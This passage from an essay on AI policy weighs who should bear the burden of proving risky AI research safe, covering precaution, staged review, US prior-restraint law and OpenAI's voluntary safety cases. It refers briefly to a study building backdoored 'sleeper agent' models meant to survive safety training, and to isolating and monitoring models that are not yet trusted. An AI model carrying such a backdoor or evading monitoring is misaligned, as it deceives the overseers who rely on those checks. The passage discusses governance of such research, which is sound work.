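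Ralston accepts that advanced AI will save lives but denies that this requires self-improving systems. Specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could provide much of the benefit. This reply is fair where a specialised model would do, but weaker for benefits that depend on a general one. Methods invented for a specialised model may also turn out to be general, as the three borderline projects showed.

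### Can anyone prove safety in advance?

A common objection to requiring developers to prove that a system is safe is that they can't do so in advance. They learn whether it is safe by building and testing it, so a rule that demands proof first would stop all development.

Statistics gives some support to this. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails in fewer than one case in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5 percent. For one case in a million, it takes about 3 million trials. The trials also have to resemble real use, and none can be run before the model is trained. Even testing a finished model can mislead, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows. When staff began limited use of a model for very long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's tests had not captured, and OpenAI had to withdraw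 access while it built new tests.

The usual reply is that nobody should ask for proof of absolute safety. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, "safe enough" means only that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) also argues that developers can begin managing risks before the final training run, and that doing so keeps the burden as small as possible.

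The reply works best if researchers have to prove something about their precautions instead of their results. Hubinger and colleagues could have shown in advance where the models would run, who could copy them and what would happen to the method afterwards, but they could not have shown that safety training would remove their backdoors. Containment can fail too, but engineers can test it before the experiment starts, even with existing models.

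Some questions about a risky experiment's result can be answered only by running the experiment. For example, if researchers must prove that they can detect deception before they may build anything deceptive, they can't do the controlled work that would provide the proof. A rule that puts the burden of proof on developers therefore needs an exception for this kind of research, and other researchers will try to claim that exception for their own work.

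### Does precaution forbid itself?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made another objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Restrictions also carry risks, so a strong precautionary principle, applied consistently, would forbid them too. A halt to AI research could delay medicines and defences against other people's AI, or give the lead to a less careful country. Its supporters can't prove that none of this will end in catastrophe, so a rule that nothing may go ahead until someone proves it safe would block both the research and the halt.

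One answer is that governments can end a halt, but nobody can recall a released model. This is partly right, but a halt can also do permanent harm if people die waiting for a treatment it delayed. A halt may also be hard to end in practice. Under MIRI's agreement, for example, either of two governments could block a lasting change to the list of restricted research.

A better answer is to apply the strong rule only to the very worst outcomes, such as extinction, and to ask whether the restriction could cause them too. A project to build a self-improving agent may have a plausible route to extinction, while requiring a laboratory to isolate its machines does not, so the rule supports the restriction. The rule becomes indecisive again when the restriction is drastic. *The Closing Window* accepts that in extreme cases an agreement might need military force against a country that breaks it, and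 force between nuclear powers is itself dangerous.

The worry about a less careful rival is the hardest to deal with. Ralston writes that there is little benefit in finishing first "if the finish line sits on the edge of a cliff". This persuades only those who already believe the danger is real, and a country that doubts it will still want to win. A weak precautionary principle mostly avoids Sunstein's objection because it requires governments to consider the drawbacks of each measure, but that requirement also means it settles fewer arguments.

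### Shifting the burden in stages

The burden of proof can shift during a review. A reviewer could first present modest evidence of danger, which the researchers would then have to answer. If the government still wanted to ban the project, it would need much stronger evidence.

| Stage | Who has to show something | What they have to show | What happens if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | The reviewer | A plausible way for this project to cause serious harm | The project goes ahead |
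| Review | The researchers | That their precautions make the risk acceptable | The project waits or accepts conditions |
| Ban | The government | Strong evidence that no conditions would be enough | The project goes ahead under conditions |

A student's card-playing program would pass the screening unless the reviewer could describe a specific route from bluffing at poker to serious harm. The backdoor study would have gone to review because its proposal described a backdoor meant to survive safety training. Hubinger and colleagues would have had to explain their containment and publication plans. To ban the study, the government would have had to show that the risk was too high even with an isolated machine and restricted publication, and it seems unlikely that it could have.

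This arrangement fits the principle that thresholds should depend on the harm a mistake would do, which means a low threshold for a review and a much higher one for a ban. The 2026 American policy on pathogens resembles the first two stages, since it sends a project to an outside body if there is a "non-trivial likelihood" of a dangerous outcome.

American courts apply the burden of proof in job discrimination cases in stages. The employee first shows basic facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer then has to produce evidence of a lawful reason for its decision. The employee still has to persuade the court that the employer discriminated. A rule for AI research would have to specify whether researchers must only produce a safety case or must also convince the reviewer with it. If they only have to produce one, a confident document with weak evidence might be enough.

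The screening stage depends on the reviewer's imagination, so it would miss a surprise like emergent misalignment unless something else about the project led to a review. Requiring too little evidence from the reviewer at this stage would cause the opposite problem. Almost any language model could help someone write malware, so if that were enough to justify a review, every project would get one, and the rule would amount to strong precaution. The reviewer should have to describe a danger that this particular project would add.

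Staged rules also need deadlines, like the 30 days China gives its expert panels. Without a deadline, a flag can become a near-ban that nobody has to justify, as it did for the suspended tuberculosis studies in the United States.

### Prior restraint in American law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, so a US government that wanted to stop the publication of AI research would bear the burden of proof. Mark and Scher examine what this would mean for a law that let officials classify AI research the way they classify nuclear secrets, and for a law that required a licence to train or release a model.

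They conclude that the First Amendment would protect academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. It probably protects the algorithms that train models, because people write, read and discuss them. It probably does not protect a model's weights, the numbers inside the finished model, because these are instructions to a machine and nobody uses them to express ideas. So it might be unconstitutional to ban publishing the method behind the sleeper agents but constitutional to ban releasing the backdoored model. Banning publication of the method would probably prevent more harm, because anyone who has it can make more such models.

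Labeling something "secret" would not by itself stop its publication. When *The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department study, in 1971, the government had to ask the courts to stop it, and the Supreme Court refused. An order that blocks publication in advance is a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government can prosecute a leak afterwards, but Mark and Scher note that officials often avoid doing so because a trial could reveal more secrets.

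To obtain such an order, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people. This wording comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, though Mark and Scher treat it as the test from the case. The court's short opinion refers only to a heavy burden, so a future court would have some room to adjust the wording.

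### The *Bernstein* and *Progressive* cases

The two lower-court cases closest to AI research settle little. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the human-readable form of a program. Export rules classed encryption software as a weapon, so he needed a government licence even to discuss Snuffle at a conference. A federal district court in California agreed with him that software could be speech and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint. An appeals court later distinguished source code from object code, the version only a machine reads, which the court did not regard as expressive.

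*Bernstein* is useful to a researcher who wants to publish a new training algorithm in an academic paper. The decision does not bind other courts, because the dispute ended before the Supreme Court could consider it. Mark and Scher think its reasoning applies narrowly to software that academics use to communicate. The decision leaves open whether a company's private training code is speech. Courts have since approved restrictions on software for simulating nuclear reactions and for making untraceable guns, mostly because of what the software does.

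The other case is the only one in which a court directly considered "born secret" information. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". A federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication, reasoning that information destructive enough could end everything, including free speech. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same material.

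In *United States v. Progressive*, a judge accepted a prior restraint on technical information. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and because no higher court ruled on the merits, it doesn't show that the Supreme Court would do the same. The case also concerned the hydrogen bomb, which several governments had already tested. Everyone knew what the bomb could do, so the only doubt was whether the article would help anyone build one.

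### Could a forecast of danger pass the test?

Mark and Scher think a restraint on AI research would survive only with hard evidence, and in 2025 they saw no demonstration of AI causing destruction on that scale. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is stronger evidence than the government had then. But the damage was repairable, and the incident doesn't show that publishing any particular paper would lead to a worse one.

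A paper on a much more efficient optimiser would probably fail most of the test. The harm might well be irreparable, since nobody can make people forget a method. But the harm would not be direct, because someone else would have to use the optimiser to train a dangerous model. It would not be immediate if that took a year, and no honest expert could say it would surely happen. The government would have the best chance of meeting the test with something closer to a recipe, such as working instructions for using an AI system to make a biological weapon.

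The test is far stricter than weighing the harms of error would suggest. With the illustrative figures used for the review board, a ban was worthwhile above a probability of about 17 percent. A government that had to show that harm was nearly certain would lose even if the probability were 50 percent. The law accepts this because a government that can silence people based on a forecast is also dangerous, and the calculation doesn't include that danger.

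Other kinds of rule face an easier test.

| What the government does | What it has to show | Could a forecast be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a publication in advance | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Probably not |
| Restricts what a model may say | A compelling interest, and a rule that restricts no more speech than necessary | Possibly |
| Regulates without regard to content | An important interest, and a rule that substantially serves it | Probably |

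The middle row relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 Supreme Court case. A charity wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two groups that the government had listed as terrorists. The court upheld a law that banned this teaching, even though the law restricted speech, and did not require proof that either group was planning an attack on the United States. Mark and Scher infer that a future harm can justify a restriction. They expect courts to accept the risk of biological weapons as a justification more readily than the risk of losing control over AI, which may seem too abstract. For the last row, courts have counted highway safety and saving energy as important interests, so preventing an AI disaster should qualify.

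Licensing would produce a staged burden of proof even if it weren't designed to. The developer would have to submit a safety case before training or releasing a model. If the licence restricted speech, the law would have to provide clear criteria, a prompt decision and a right to go to court, where the government would have to justify a refusal. No existing agency has the authority to run such a scheme, so Congress would have to pass a law. The agency running it would then have to support its criteria with evidence, which could be difficult for a criterion such as "dramatically" cheaper training.

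The government can still attach conditions to its research money, as the pathogen rules do, but the leading AI companies don't depend on that money.

### OpenAI's burden on itself

OpenAI has voluntarily taken on part of the burden of proof, without a legal duty to do so. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, but doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

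Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the policy, adds that OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence doesn't meet its standard.

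The review before internal deployment is the more unusual of the two. During research, the company relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training to make a model behave. Employees' ordinary work gives the model access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so the model must first pass tests of how it behaves and how easily people can monitor it. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the model stays in isolation if nobody can produce good enough evidence.

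This burden applies to models and training runs. Neither policy requires anyone to show that a new line of research is safe to begin, so a team with an idea for a self-improvement method would face no review until it had something to train or deploy.

The main criticism is that the company writes the standard, produces the evidence and decides whether the evidence is good enough. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Other leading companies also leave approval to their own governing bodies, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. METR objects that companies which develop models in secret put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent. Anthony Aguirre made a similar complaint when the superintelligence statement came out,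 saying that nobody building these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK".

A voluntary burden of proof can still constrain a company. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But in the same announcement, the company said it was rewriting the rules it would have to meet. It was tightening them this time, but it could loosen them the same way if a rival got ahead.

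OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders check its evidence, which deals with the worry that nobody else sees it. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, with procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. A legal burden would add an official who could reject the safety case and would have to defend that decision in court if the company challenged it.
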